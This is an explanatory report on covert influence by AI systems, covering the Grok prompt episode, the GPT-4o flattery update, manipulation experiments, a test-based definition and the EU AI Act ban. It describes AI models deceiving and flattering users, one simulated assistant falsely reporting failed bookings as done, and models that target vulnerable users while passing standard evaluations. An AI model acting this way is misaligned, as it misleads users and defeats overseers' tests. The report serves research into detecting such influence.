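# Covert influence by AI systems on decisions, learning and public opinion: how to define it and how to detect it

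## What covert influence by AI systems is and where it comes from

Covert influence by an AI system means steering a person's choices, learning or opinions while that person cannot see the steering, its aim or its source. The systems that can do this include chatbots, writing assistants, study tools and the algorithms that rank social media posts. Sometimes a company or an employee intends the steering, but it can also arise unintentionally from training. Scholars disagree about whether unintended steering should count as covert influence.

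A well-documented case began at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, when an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok. Newsday (2025) reported that Grok then began telling users of the social network X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got a reply about violence against white farmers. Another user asked how often the broadcaster HBO had changed its name, and Grok gave the number, then immediately began discussing South Africa (Nolan and Smith, 2025, *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*).

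Nearly two days after the change, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", but did not name the employee. When Fortune asked Grok for an explanation, the chatbot replied that its makers had told it to accept the genocide story as real. This reply is weak evidence, because a chatbot can generate a false account of its instructions as fluently as a true one. In addition, xAI had not answered Fortune's questions when the article appeared, and the HBO reply was worded as sceptical of both sides.

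Users could see the replies, which were so far off the subject that people noticed at once, but they could not see the instruction, who had written it or what it was for. Golbeck guessed that someone had made a mistake, so that the topic came up "a lot more often than it was supposed to". If she was right, a correctly written instruction would have affected only conversations about South Africa, where a slanted answer looks much like any other. The cases of covert influence that become public are probably the ones that were badly carried out.

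### How a language model is trained and instructed

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of text. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company then trains it on examples of ideal answers written by people or existing models. The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals can measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves.

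The operator (the company or person who configures the system and offers it to users) can also change the model's behavior more quickly through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the model receives before the conversation and that users normally do not see. Editing the system prompt requires no training, and this is what the xAI employee did.

### Decisions, learning and public opinion

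Researchers run randomised experiments to find out whether hidden steering affects people. They assign people to groups at random, and one group might use a slanted assistant while another uses a neutral one. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured. If the groups differ afterwards by more than chance would explain, the assistant is the cause.

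Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people an assistant to talk to about imaginary purchases and personal conflicts. Some of the assistants had a hidden aim of pushing a harmful option. In the personal conflicts, people switched to a harmful option in 42% of cases with the simpler of two manipulative assistants and 13% with the neutral one. For purchases, the figures were about 61% and 28% (the abstract gives 62% and 36%, an unexplained discrepancy). At least three quarters of each manipulated group still found the assistant helpful. Nobody had real money at stake, so the effect may not be the same size in real shopping.

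Covert influence on learning can occur when a student asks a chatbot to summarize a historical event. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 Americans read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia summaries and others read summaries by OpenAI's model GPT-4o, all factually accurate. Readers then gave their views on related issues, which the researchers scored from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.47 after Wikipedia and 3.57 after GPT-4o.

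A tenth of a point is hard to judge without knowing how much people's answers vary anyway. The standard deviation (SD) measures that spread, and researchers divide by it to compare studies that used different questionnaires:

effect in SDs = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

The history summaries shifted opinion by 0.14 standard deviations (SD), which can be compared with the results of *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). Participants in that study used a chatbot for weeks, and for some of them it covertly argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. This moved opinion by 0.034 SD, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points. Support for a specific payment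 of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point with the covert chatbot and 21 with the open conversation. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 SD moves a person from the exact middle past about 14% of the population, and a shift of 0.034 SD moves them past about 1%. Answers varied more in this study than in the history experiment, so a shift of a tenth of a point here would equal only about 0.07 SD.

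A social media feed can shift public opinion without any chatbot. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which nearly 5,000 American users of X were randomly assigned to the ranked feed or the chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been on the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The share with a negative view of Ukraine's president rose from 33% to 41%. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect, partly, it seems, because people kept following the accounts the algorithm had shown them. X had published the algorithm's source code some months earlier, but probably few users could have said what it favoured.

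Writing assistants can influence the opinions of the people who use them. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments by Mor Naaman's team at Cornell, with over 2,500 participants, in which an assistant suggested slanted completions for short essays on questions such as the death penalty. Participants' stated views moved almost half a point towards the assistant's side on a five-point scale. Even people who accepted none of its suggestions shifted. Roughly three quarters of those with AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

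### An operator's hidden instruction

The simplest source of covert influence is an instruction that an operator writes into the system prompt, as in the Grok episode. The model receives the instruction with every conversation, but the user sees only the resulting answers. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) built test systems from two small, unmodified models, using little more than prompts and rules for when to apply them. The systems had ten kinds of hidden agenda, from product promotion to political slant. The paper also cites reports of mental health apps whose prompts included instructions to promote drug sales without telling users that this was advertising.

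An instruction can be much subtler than Grok's. In the basic income experiment, the chatbot was instructed to bring up the subject only where it fit naturally into the conversation, and at most once in a relevant session.

Publishing system prompts is the obvious remedy, and xAI began doing so after the May episode. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), only Anthropic and xAI, among the eight companies it examined, published theirs as of November 2025. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were among those that did not. Anthropic's disclosure covers its own website and apps, but not the products other businesses build on its models. Published prompts can also be incomplete. When Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI blamed a prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". The software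 developer Simon Willison pointed out that this line was missing from xAI's published prompt history. *Playing with the dials of belief* notes that, for most assistants, outsiders know little about how companies choose these settings or how often they change them.

### Slanted training

A model can also acquire a slant in training. Its training text covers some views more than others, the people who write and rate sample answers have their own opinions, and a developer may choose examples to push the model toward a particular view. Each of these changes which facts and words the model tends to choose. The resulting slant appears in many answers on a subject, and nobody can remove it by deleting an instruction.

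The history summaries are probably a case of this. The researchers had asked GPT-4o to write as a historian and teacher, which might have affected the result, but the liberal framing persisted without that request and appeared for many similar events. Summaries that they deliberately slanted in a liberal direction moved readers by 0.28 SD, twice as far as the default ones. The effect of the default summaries is fragile, however, because Shu and colleagues could not detect it among liberal, moderate or conservative readers when they analysed each group separately.

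This kind of lean can reach people who never use a chatbot. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that models from several popular families push texts in a particular direction when they edit people's writing on contested topics. Readers of an edited post take it for the view of the person who signed it. No one can tell from the output alone whether any developer wanted the lean.

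### Optimisation for approval or engagement

Steering can also emerge without anyone intending it, when training rewards it. Suppose a company rewards its model whenever users click thumbs-up. Training then makes approved answers more likely regardless of why users approved of them, so it will favour flattery or a convenient lie if these earn more clicks than the truth.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed this process in simulation. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and had other language models play the users and give the feedback. After each round, they retrained the model on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations. The simulations covered therapy-like talks, travel booking, advice on risky actions, and political questions.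 Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The booking assistant, whose booking tool always failed, learned to tell users that the booking had gone through. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use or violence in users who wanted that encouragement.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from cues in their background and behaved properly with the rest. It looked no different from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity, so average scores can miss this kind of targeted behavior.

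The attempted remedies sometimes made things worse. Adding safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, barely reduced the harm in therapy conversations but improved scores on the standard tests. When a second model removed harmful conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped lying but learned to talk people out of the trip instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

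All the users in the study were simulated and built to be exploitable, so it cannot be used to estimate how often such behaviour arises in products. It does show that the mechanism works, and larger models from another family, Google's Gemma 2, developed the same behaviour. Williams and colleagues also cite a parallel study by Wen and others, in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead real people about whether the models' answers were correct.

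Five months later, a version of the problem reached the public when OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users by OpenAI's count in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began restoring the old version on Monday.

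OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The episode is therefore consistent with the simulation, but it doesn't prove that the clicks alone were to blame. Before launch, the automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, and it released the update on the basis of the evaluations and user trial. User approval was unlikely to reveal the problem, because the model had learned to win approval.

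Social media companies have long optimised their feeds for engagement. In an experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, the ranked feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations while promoting conservative content and demoting posts by traditional media. The pursuit of engagement is a plausible cause of this pattern, because earlier work they cite found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the company. However, their experiment could not separate the effect of pursuing engagement from that of Musk's wishes.

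### Material planted for models to repeat

People with no access to an AI system can try to steer it by publishing a claim on many web pages, in a form that software will pick up. Developers may then include those pages in training data, or a chatbot with web search may retrieve them while answering a question. Either way, the chatbot can restate the claim in its own neutral tone, and the user won't see who made it unless they check the sources. Srivastav and colleagues count data poisoning, the planting of doctored material in training data, among the deliberate routes to a hidden agenda. The operator may know no more about it than the user does, and the full system prompt would not reveal it.

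## Writing a definition that can be tested

The cases so far involved different kinds of concealment. Grok's users could see that it kept bringing up South Africa, but not that an employee had told it to. People who read a post edited by a model may not know that a model was involved at all. Testing a system for covert influence requires first deciding what the affected person has to be unaware of, because a check for one kind of concealment can miss the others.

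An invented example shows the differences. A town is about to vote on rent control, a legal limit on how much landlords can raise rents. The local secondary school gives its students an AI study assistant. The company that operates the assistant has added an instruction to its system prompt to give more room to the evidence against rent control when answering housing questions, and not to mention this instruction. A student writing a civics essay asks what happens when a city limits rents. The assistant describes landlords who sold their flats and builders who stopped building, but leaves out tenants who were able to stay in their homes. Every sentence in the answer is true. Some of the students are old enough to vote, and others will discuss the essay with their families.

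At least five things can be hidden in a case like this, and most cases are covert in some respects and open in others.

| Case | That influence is happening | Its aim | Its method | Who is behind it | That an AI is speaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok in May 2025 | Open | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Open |
| The study assistant (invented) | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Partly open | Open |
| A post that a model slanted while editing it | Hidden | Possibly none | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
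| A labelled political advert shown to selected voters | Open | Open | Partly hidden | Open | Does not apply |

The student knows the company's name from the login page, but doesn't know that the company has taken a side. The student would learn nothing new from a notice that said "You are talking to an AI", though readers of the edited post would learn a lot from a similar one.

### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

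Philosophers have mostly studied concealment as part of manipulation. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as influencing someone's decisions intentionally and covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the person is not consciously aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. A disclosure on page nine of the terms of service would probably leave an influence covert, because hardly anyone would find it.

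Their best argument starts from the fact that people do not feel manipulated by most of the influences in their lives. People can usually notice an influence, think about it and allow for it. A shopper will discount a seller's praise if they know the seller earns a commission, but has no reason to if the commission is secret.

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk rejects the view that manipulation must be concealed, but adds an argument in its favour. Suppose the target can see exactly what the manipulator is doing. If she goes along willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong with the influence, and if she goes along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. Requiring concealment leaves room for manipulation between persuasion and coercion, both of which are usually open.

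The counterexamples are still strong. In one that Klenk takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father who doesn't want his daughter to travel to New York spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. He knows this will make her feel guilty, and she cancels the trip. He hides nothing, yet most people would call this manipulative. Klenk's own example is a woman who works in online marketing and sees more and more adverts for baby products as she nears thirty. She understands exactly why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

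Susser and colleagues reply that people who manipulate openly have usually tried to hide what they were doing and failed. We may call such people manipulative, but strictly speaking they succeed in manipulating only when the target is unaware. This reply fits the baby adverts badly, since nobody tried very hard to hide anything. Klenk also points out that if manipulation has to be successfully hidden, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride hasn't manipulated a buyer who sees through it, whether by alertness or luck. Victims would then seem partly responsible for preventing their own manipulation, and governments would be tempted to educate the public and leave the manipulators alone.

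A definition could instead require only that the aim be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) describes several such proposals. The philosopher Radim Belohrad, for instance, holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. But a teenager who nags for a new phone has an obvious aim, and many people would still count nagging as manipulation.

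Concealment is also not enough to make an influence manipulative. A patient may be unaware of everything a nurse does during an operation, but the nurse is not manipulating the patient. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) sensibly treats covertness as an imperfect proxy for manipulation, since more covertness means more manipulation on average but not in every case.

Klenk's argument is the stronger one for the ordinary meaning of "manipulation". Testers can accept it and still check AI systems for covert influence, as long as nobody takes a clean result to mean that the system doesn't manipulate. Detecting open manipulation, such as a chatbot guilt-tripping its users, requires a different test. Klenk's salesman example also suggests that testers should judge concealment by how the system is set up rather than by whether one sharp student notices the influence.

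### Indifference to reasons, and induced mistakes

On Klenk's account, which does not require concealment, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something and picks a method of bringing it about. The manipulator does not care whether that method shows the person any reasons for doing so. Klenk first called this careless influence, but renamed it indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation* because "careless" suggested a lazy person, while many manipulators plan carefully.

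The company that runs the study assistant fits this description if it chose its examples for their effect on votes and would have chosen them whether or not they helped students understand rent control. The account also fits systems trained on thumbs-up clicks, because that training rewards good reasons only to the extent that they get clicks. But it is broad enough to include parents of small children, who often choose an approach because it works rather than because it explains. Klenk accepts that this makes them manipulative, in a sense that implies no blame. A test based on his account would flag a large share of ordinary product design, and testers would still have to pick out the worrying cases.

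Robert Noggle defines manipulation by what happens in the target's mind. In 1996 he proposed that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice. In his 2025 book, *Manipulation*, he says more simply that manipulation works by introducing a mistake into a person's mental states or processes.

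This explains what is wrong with the study assistant. The student's attention is on half of the evidence, and she takes it for the whole, although the assistant has given her no false belief about any study. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a simpler case of the same thing, in which someone who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about recent crashes. The crashes are all real, so a tester who only checked facts would pass this person as well as the study assistant.

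It is hard to decide what counts as a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers, including Noggle in 1996, judge this by what the influencer regards as faulty, while others want an objective standard. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) uses the term in its title for Noggle's approach. To apply that approach to a language model, a tester must say what the model regards as faulty, and there is no agreed way to do that. To apply an objective standard, the tester must say how much attention each side of the rent control debate deserves, which is close to the question the town is voting on.

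### Four elements and how to measure them

An AI system may manipulate people even if nobody designed it to, and Carroll and colleagues set out to describe such cases. They found four elements in earlier definitions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They discussed how to measure each element but did not combine them into one definition.

A system has an incentive for some behaviour if that behaviour increases the reward it receives in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, in which arrows link the system's decisions, the things those decisions affect, and the reward. For a video recommender, one path might be:

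recommended video → viewer's tastes → later viewing → reward

The path from decision to reward runs through the viewer's tastes, so the system has an incentive to change them. It may never do so, because it lacks the data or ability. A model can also learn manipulative habits without any such path, by imitating novels and web pages in which people manipulate each other. The diagrams are hard to draw for language models because it isn't clear what the boxes should be, and nobody had applied the method to one when Carroll and colleagues wrote. The method would also miss the study assistant, whose model was never rewarded for votes against rent control. The operator has that incentive, and a diagram of the model's training would not include it.

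Carroll and colleagues use a notion of intent that is less demanding than the everyday one and can apply to AI systems. A system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective. A tester can measure this by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the system adjusts to keep its influence. The simulated therapy chatbot adjusted in much this way when it gave harmful encouragement only to the few users who would reward it.

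A newer method is to read what a model writes before it answers. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models write out private thoughts alongside each reply to a simulated user, and judges scored both the thoughts and the replies for manipulative strategies. Such thoughts are useful evidence, but, like Grok's account of its own instructions, they may not be true. They may also leave out the plan if someone else made it. The study assistant, for example, could follow its instruction without any reasoning about the vote.

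Leaving out intent also has a drawback. A system that tries actions at random may once take a hidden, harmful one that happens to raise its reward, and Carroll and colleagues think a definition that counts this as manipulation is too loose. A tester can avoid most such cases by requiring a consistent pattern, which repeated questions can establish without showing what the system intends.

Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking people about this is unreliable, because they may be wrong about how a system works and because survey participants tend to agree with what an interviewer suggests. A tester could instead measure how well users understand the system, but every chatbot would then rate as highly covert, since almost nobody understands a language model in detail. Carroll and colleagues leave open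 whether covertness should depend on ignorance of how the system decides, of how its developer trained it, or of the fact that a system is operating at all. A tester has to choose before collecting any data. For the study assistant, whether students know about the instruction matters far more than whether they understand neural networks.

Harm is the hardest element to measure. Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. It is hard to choose the alternative to compare against. People's earlier states are a poor baseline because people change anyway, often for the better. For a recommender, the alternative might be a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's product or no platform at all. The experiment on X's feed used the chronological one, which was a reasonable choice, though the result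 applies only to that comparison. Someone also has to judge whether the change was bad. If the study assistant turns a student against rent control, people will tend to judge whether she was harmed according to how they would vote.

Harm to individuals can also be the wrong measure. Suppose 1,000 voters use the assistant and it switches 3% of them from yes to no. Each of those 30 people loses very little, because a single vote rarely decides anything. But yes loses 30 votes and no gains 30, which moves the margin by 60 and could decide the result in a small town. The EU's ban on manipulative AI makes significant harm a condition, but a tester who did the same would have to decide who is right about rent control before reporting a hidden instruction about it.

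### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Part of this difficulty disappears once testers separate effects on a person's reasoning from what happens afterwards. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) calls damage to a person's reasoning "process harm" and bad consequences "outcome harm". Either can occur without the other. An assistant may give honest reasons for counting calories, and an underweight user may come to harm by acting on them. The study assistant may lead a student to the same view she would have reached after reading everything, even though the operator has kept half of the evidence from her.

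El-Sayed and colleagues recommend paying more attention to the process of persuasion. Technology companies have mostly policed outcomes, but these depend heavily on the person and the setting, and people agree more readily that manipulation is a wrong way to change minds. The researchers define output as manipulative if it is likely to change or reinforce what people believe, prefer or do, and if it exploits mental shortcuts or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. Because this definition concerns a text's likely effects, a tester can apply it before the text has persuaded anyone and without determining what the machine intends.

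They also admit that the line between manipulation and rational persuasion (influence by reasons and evidence that a person can inspect and reject) is hard to draw in practice. A fitness coach may cite sound research on exercise and shame the client's body in the same session. Even accurate arguments can be manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues count technical language that the listener cannot follow as disguised manipulation, which seems right for a study assistant that overwhelms a fifteen-year-old with econometrics.

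In their scheme, manipulation always involves process harm, to a person's autonomy or to the soundness of their thinking. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, however, argues that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who alleges a loss of autonomy needs empirical evidence for it. That is a good rule for testers, because a manipulative sentence in a transcript is evidence of what the system did, but its effect on the reader has to be established separately.

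Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, turned the distinction into two measurements, propensity (how often a model uses manipulative tactics) and efficacy (how much people's beliefs or behaviour change after talking to it). Propensity did not consistently predict efficacy in their experiments, so a low count of manipulative tactics cannot replace a test on people.

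### A working definition and the disclosure test

These arguments favour a definition that leaves out intent and harm and treats them as separate findings. An AI system covertly influences people if:

1. it consistently moves their choices, learning or opinions in a particular direction, compared with a stated baseline (the behaviour or group with which the tester compares it);
2. the steering, its aim or its source is hidden, so that someone using the system in the ordinary way does not know about it and could not easily find out; and
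3. people who learned the hidden fact before responding would respond differently.

Hidden steering includes a hidden method, and a hidden source includes the fact that the speaker is an AI.

The disclosure test is the requirement that people would respond differently if they knew about the influence. It excludes hidden facts whose disclosure would change nothing, such as which data centre runs the students' assistant. The philosopher Alan Strudler set out a similar condition in a 2005 passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He counted it as manipulation to change someone's behaviour through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". The disclosure test is easier to meet than Strudler's condition, because an influence can meet it even if some of its effect would remain after disclosure.

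An experiment can apply the test with three groups. The first reads a neutral answer about rent control, the second reads the slanted answer, and the third reads the slanted answer with a notice: "The company that runs this assistant has told it to favour the case against rent control." All three groups then say how they would vote.

total steering = support after the slanted answer − support after the neutral answer

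part that depends on concealment = support after the slanted answer − support after the slanted answer with the notice

Suppose support for rent control is 50% after the neutral answer, 42% after the slanted answer, and 48% after the slanted answer with the notice. The slanted answer lowers support by 8 points, and 6 of those points depend on students not knowing about the instruction. Its arguments still lower support by the other 2 points when students do know.

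*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 488 people and a chatbot that had a harmful hidden objective. Participants' beliefs moved 78% less towards that objective when the interface showed them the chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives. The interface also showed how the tactics might harm them, so part of the drop may come from alarm rather than the facts disclosed. A fourth group, shown an equally prominent notice about something harmless, would help separate the two effects.

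This test depends on what people in general would do if they knew about the influence, so one student finding the instruction does not clear the operator. Klenk's objection about the lucky car buyer therefore does not apply here.

### Five difficult cases

Nudges are small changes to how someone presents a choice, made to steer people without removing any option. A nutrition label is an open nudge that works by informing people. Susser and colleagues consider putting the salad at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly manipulative, though perhaps justified. The disclosure test can be run here as an experiment, in which the cafeteria puts up a sign explaining why the salad is there and measures how much people take. If they take as much as before, the nudge fails the third condition and is not covert influence. A surgeon's choice of words is more likely to count as covert influence if the surgeon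 says that an operation has a 90% survival rate, knowing that patients are more likely to agree than if they hear that 10% die. Many patients would want to hear it both ways, and some might then decide differently.

Advertising that carries an honest label is mostly open. If a landlords' association pays for an advert against rent control and the label discloses this, viewers can discount the advert. The method may still be hidden, though. A tenant might react differently if she learned that she was shown the advert because the company had inferred from her searches that she was worried about eviction. The woman who sees baby adverts knows who is behind them and why she was shown them, and she wavers anyway, so her case is not covert influence on the working definition, though Klenk may well be right that it is manipulation.

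In April 2025, users of the updated GPT-4o could see its praise, but not that it flattered people whether or not they deserved it. Someone whose business plan the model called brilliant would probably think again on learning that it says so about most plans. That makes the flattery covert influence, even though OpenAI had not wanted it. A routine "great question" is harmless by the same test because nobody believes it. El-Sayed and colleagues list praise and flattery among the features that build trust, so the effect of flattery may show up later, when the user accepts advice on something else.

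The accounts disagree most about accidental bias. GPT-4o's history summaries moved readers slightly in a liberal direction, and there is no evidence that anyone planned this. Susser and colleagues require intention, so they would not call it manipulation. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* instead requires that the influence not be accidental, and the working definition is closer to this. It treats a lean that recurs across answers as steering, and errors that push some readers left and others right as noise. Steering becomes covert influence if readers who knew about it would respond differently, whether or not anyone intended it, though intention still matters a great deal for blame.

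The hardest case is a teacher's choice of examples. A teacher with one hour for rent control has to leave out most of the evidence, and so does any study assistant. People defend nudges on similar grounds, arguing that something has to be at eye level, so there is no reason to object if the manager chooses it on purpose. In reply, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on a crowded underground train who is bound to bump into other passengers. He deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out of the door to make him late for his interview. He could not have avoided bumping into people, but that does not excuse bumping his rival on purpose.

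So the reason for the choice matters. If a teacher picked two studies because they are short and clear, telling her students this won't change their minds about rent control. If she picked them to produce a no vote, and would lose her influence by saying so, she is doing what the study assistant does. If her class has known her politics for years, the influence is open. Students are used to allowing for a teacher's politics, but they may assume that a study assistant has none.

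### Weaknesses of the test

The result depends on how the notice is worded. "This assistant emphasises effects on housing supply" and "This assistant is trying to trick you" could describe the same instruction but would produce very different results. People may also reject a sound answer because they dislike its source. If students trusted any text less after learning that an AI had written it, a balanced answer would meet the third condition but not the first, so the definition needs both.

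Knowing about an influence doesn't always weaken it. Many mental shortcuts still affect people who have read about them, and a notice that arrives after someone has formed an opinion may come too late. An influence that survives disclosure is not covert on this definition, but it may still be manipulative, and a report that clears a system of covert influence should include that caveat. A tester who compares only averages can also miss the notice's effect. If it makes some students more favourable to rent control and others less, the average may not change even though nearly everyone responded.

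The neutral answer is also open to dispute, because both campaigns will have views on what it should contain. Having supporters of each side approve the text in advance would help, and so would using several neutral versions, but no baseline for a political question will satisfy everyone.

Finally, the tester has to know what is hidden in order to disclose it. An outsider who suspects the study assistant of covert influence hasn't seen its system prompt, but can still ask it many questions about rent control, count how often each side's evidence appears, and use a notice that reports only the count: "In our tests, this assistant gave evidence against rent control twice as often as evidence for it."

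## Reading the EU ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. The ban covers much less than the working definition above, mainly because it requires significant harm. Recital 29, part of the Act's preamble, explains some of the terms. Recitals are not binding, but judges can use them to interpret unclear provisions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the fullest explanation. They are not binding either, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

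The ban applies if all of these conditions hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
4. They do so by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
5. People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
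6. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique, through the changed behaviour, to the harm. The Commission does not list this link among its conditions, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sensibly does, since no case can succeed without it. The study assistant with the hidden instruction against rent control is a useful test case for the conditions.

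### Three kinds of technique

The Act defines none of the three kinds of technique. The word "subliminal" caused particular trouble during drafting, because early versions of this provision covered no other technique. Psychologists usually use it for a stimulus that affects people without their noticing, such as an image flashed briefly on a screen. Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues (2023) argued in *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* that this meaning was too narrow for the law. Such stimuli have weak effects that tend to vanish within a tenth of a second, and one person may notice a stimulus that another misses. The narrow meaning would also exclude most of the AI influence people worry about. For example, Uber has sent drivers messages such as "You are $6 away from making $40" to keep them from ending their shifts. The drivers could read the message, but many may not have realised that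 the target was arbitrary.

Bermúdez and colleagues proposed calling a technique subliminal if people are likely to remain unaware of the attempt to influence them, of how it works, or of its effects on their decisions, values or beliefs. The European Commission later adopted almost the same three-part test. The Commission's examples include misdirection, in which a system draws attention to one thing so that people do not notice another. On this reading, the study assistant uses a subliminal technique, because it directs students' attention to half of the evidence and they don't know that it is trying to influence them.

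A definition this wide could cover almost any recommender system, because few users know how one works. Bermúdez and colleagues reply that a technique must produce the unawareness predictably, and that the ban applies only if distortion and harm follow. This is a fair reply, but it makes the ban's scope depend mostly on the other conditions.

A court might also prefer the older meaning of "subliminal". Five of the Commission's seven examples of subliminal techniques involve sights, sounds or touches that people cannot consciously notice. EU media law already bans subliminal techniques in commercials (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*), and in that law the term has traditionally referred to such stimuli. The Commission also wants courts and authorities to read the whole ban narrowly, because it carries the Act's highest fines.

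The European Commission understands purposefully manipulative techniques as those that are designed to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, or that "objectively aim" to do so. They typically exploit biases or personal weaknesses. Examples include background sound that makes users anxious and messages tailored to a person's weaknesses using their personal data. The techniques need not be hidden. Recital 29 extends the ban to cases where people know about an attempt to influence them but cannot control or resist it. An AI companion that openly guilt-tripped its users could therefore qualify, which fits Klenk's view that manipulation can be open.

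Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. A clear example is a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam. A chatbot that sometimes invents facts by accident will usually fall outside the ban if its provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive settings such as health, education and elections. The study assistant's technique may still count as deceptive even though all its sentences are true. The European Commission suggests consumer law as a guide, and the Court of Justice has held under that law that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts people's decisions.

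Of the techniques the ban covers, only subliminal ones have to be covert to qualify. Concealment still matters for the others, because the Commission counts knowing how a system might affect one's behaviour as part of making an informed decision. Openness can also take a system out of the ban. For instance, an app may use subliminal techniques to teach a foreign language if it operates transparently and its users freely agree.

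### Objective or effect

The original proposal covered only systems meant to distort behaviour. Legislators later added the words "or the effect", so an authority can now prove either the objective of distorting behaviour or the effect. The objective may be that of the company that provides the system or the organisation that uses it. According to the European Commission, it may even be the system's own, since a system can pursue goals that nobody explicitly programmed. The objective need not match the purpose stated in the product's documents. For the study assistant, the instruction in the system prompt would be strong evidence of an objective, even if the company's brochure advertised the assistant only as a way to write better essays.

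If nobody wrote such an instruction, or nobody can find it, the authority can rely on the effect. The Commission gives the example of a chatbot intended to promote a healthy lifestyle that gets some users to exercise without rest or water. If a user could foreseeably follow this advice and have a heart attack, the ban can apply even though the provider did not intend this. The effect need not have occurred yet, provided there are sufficient signs that it is likely.

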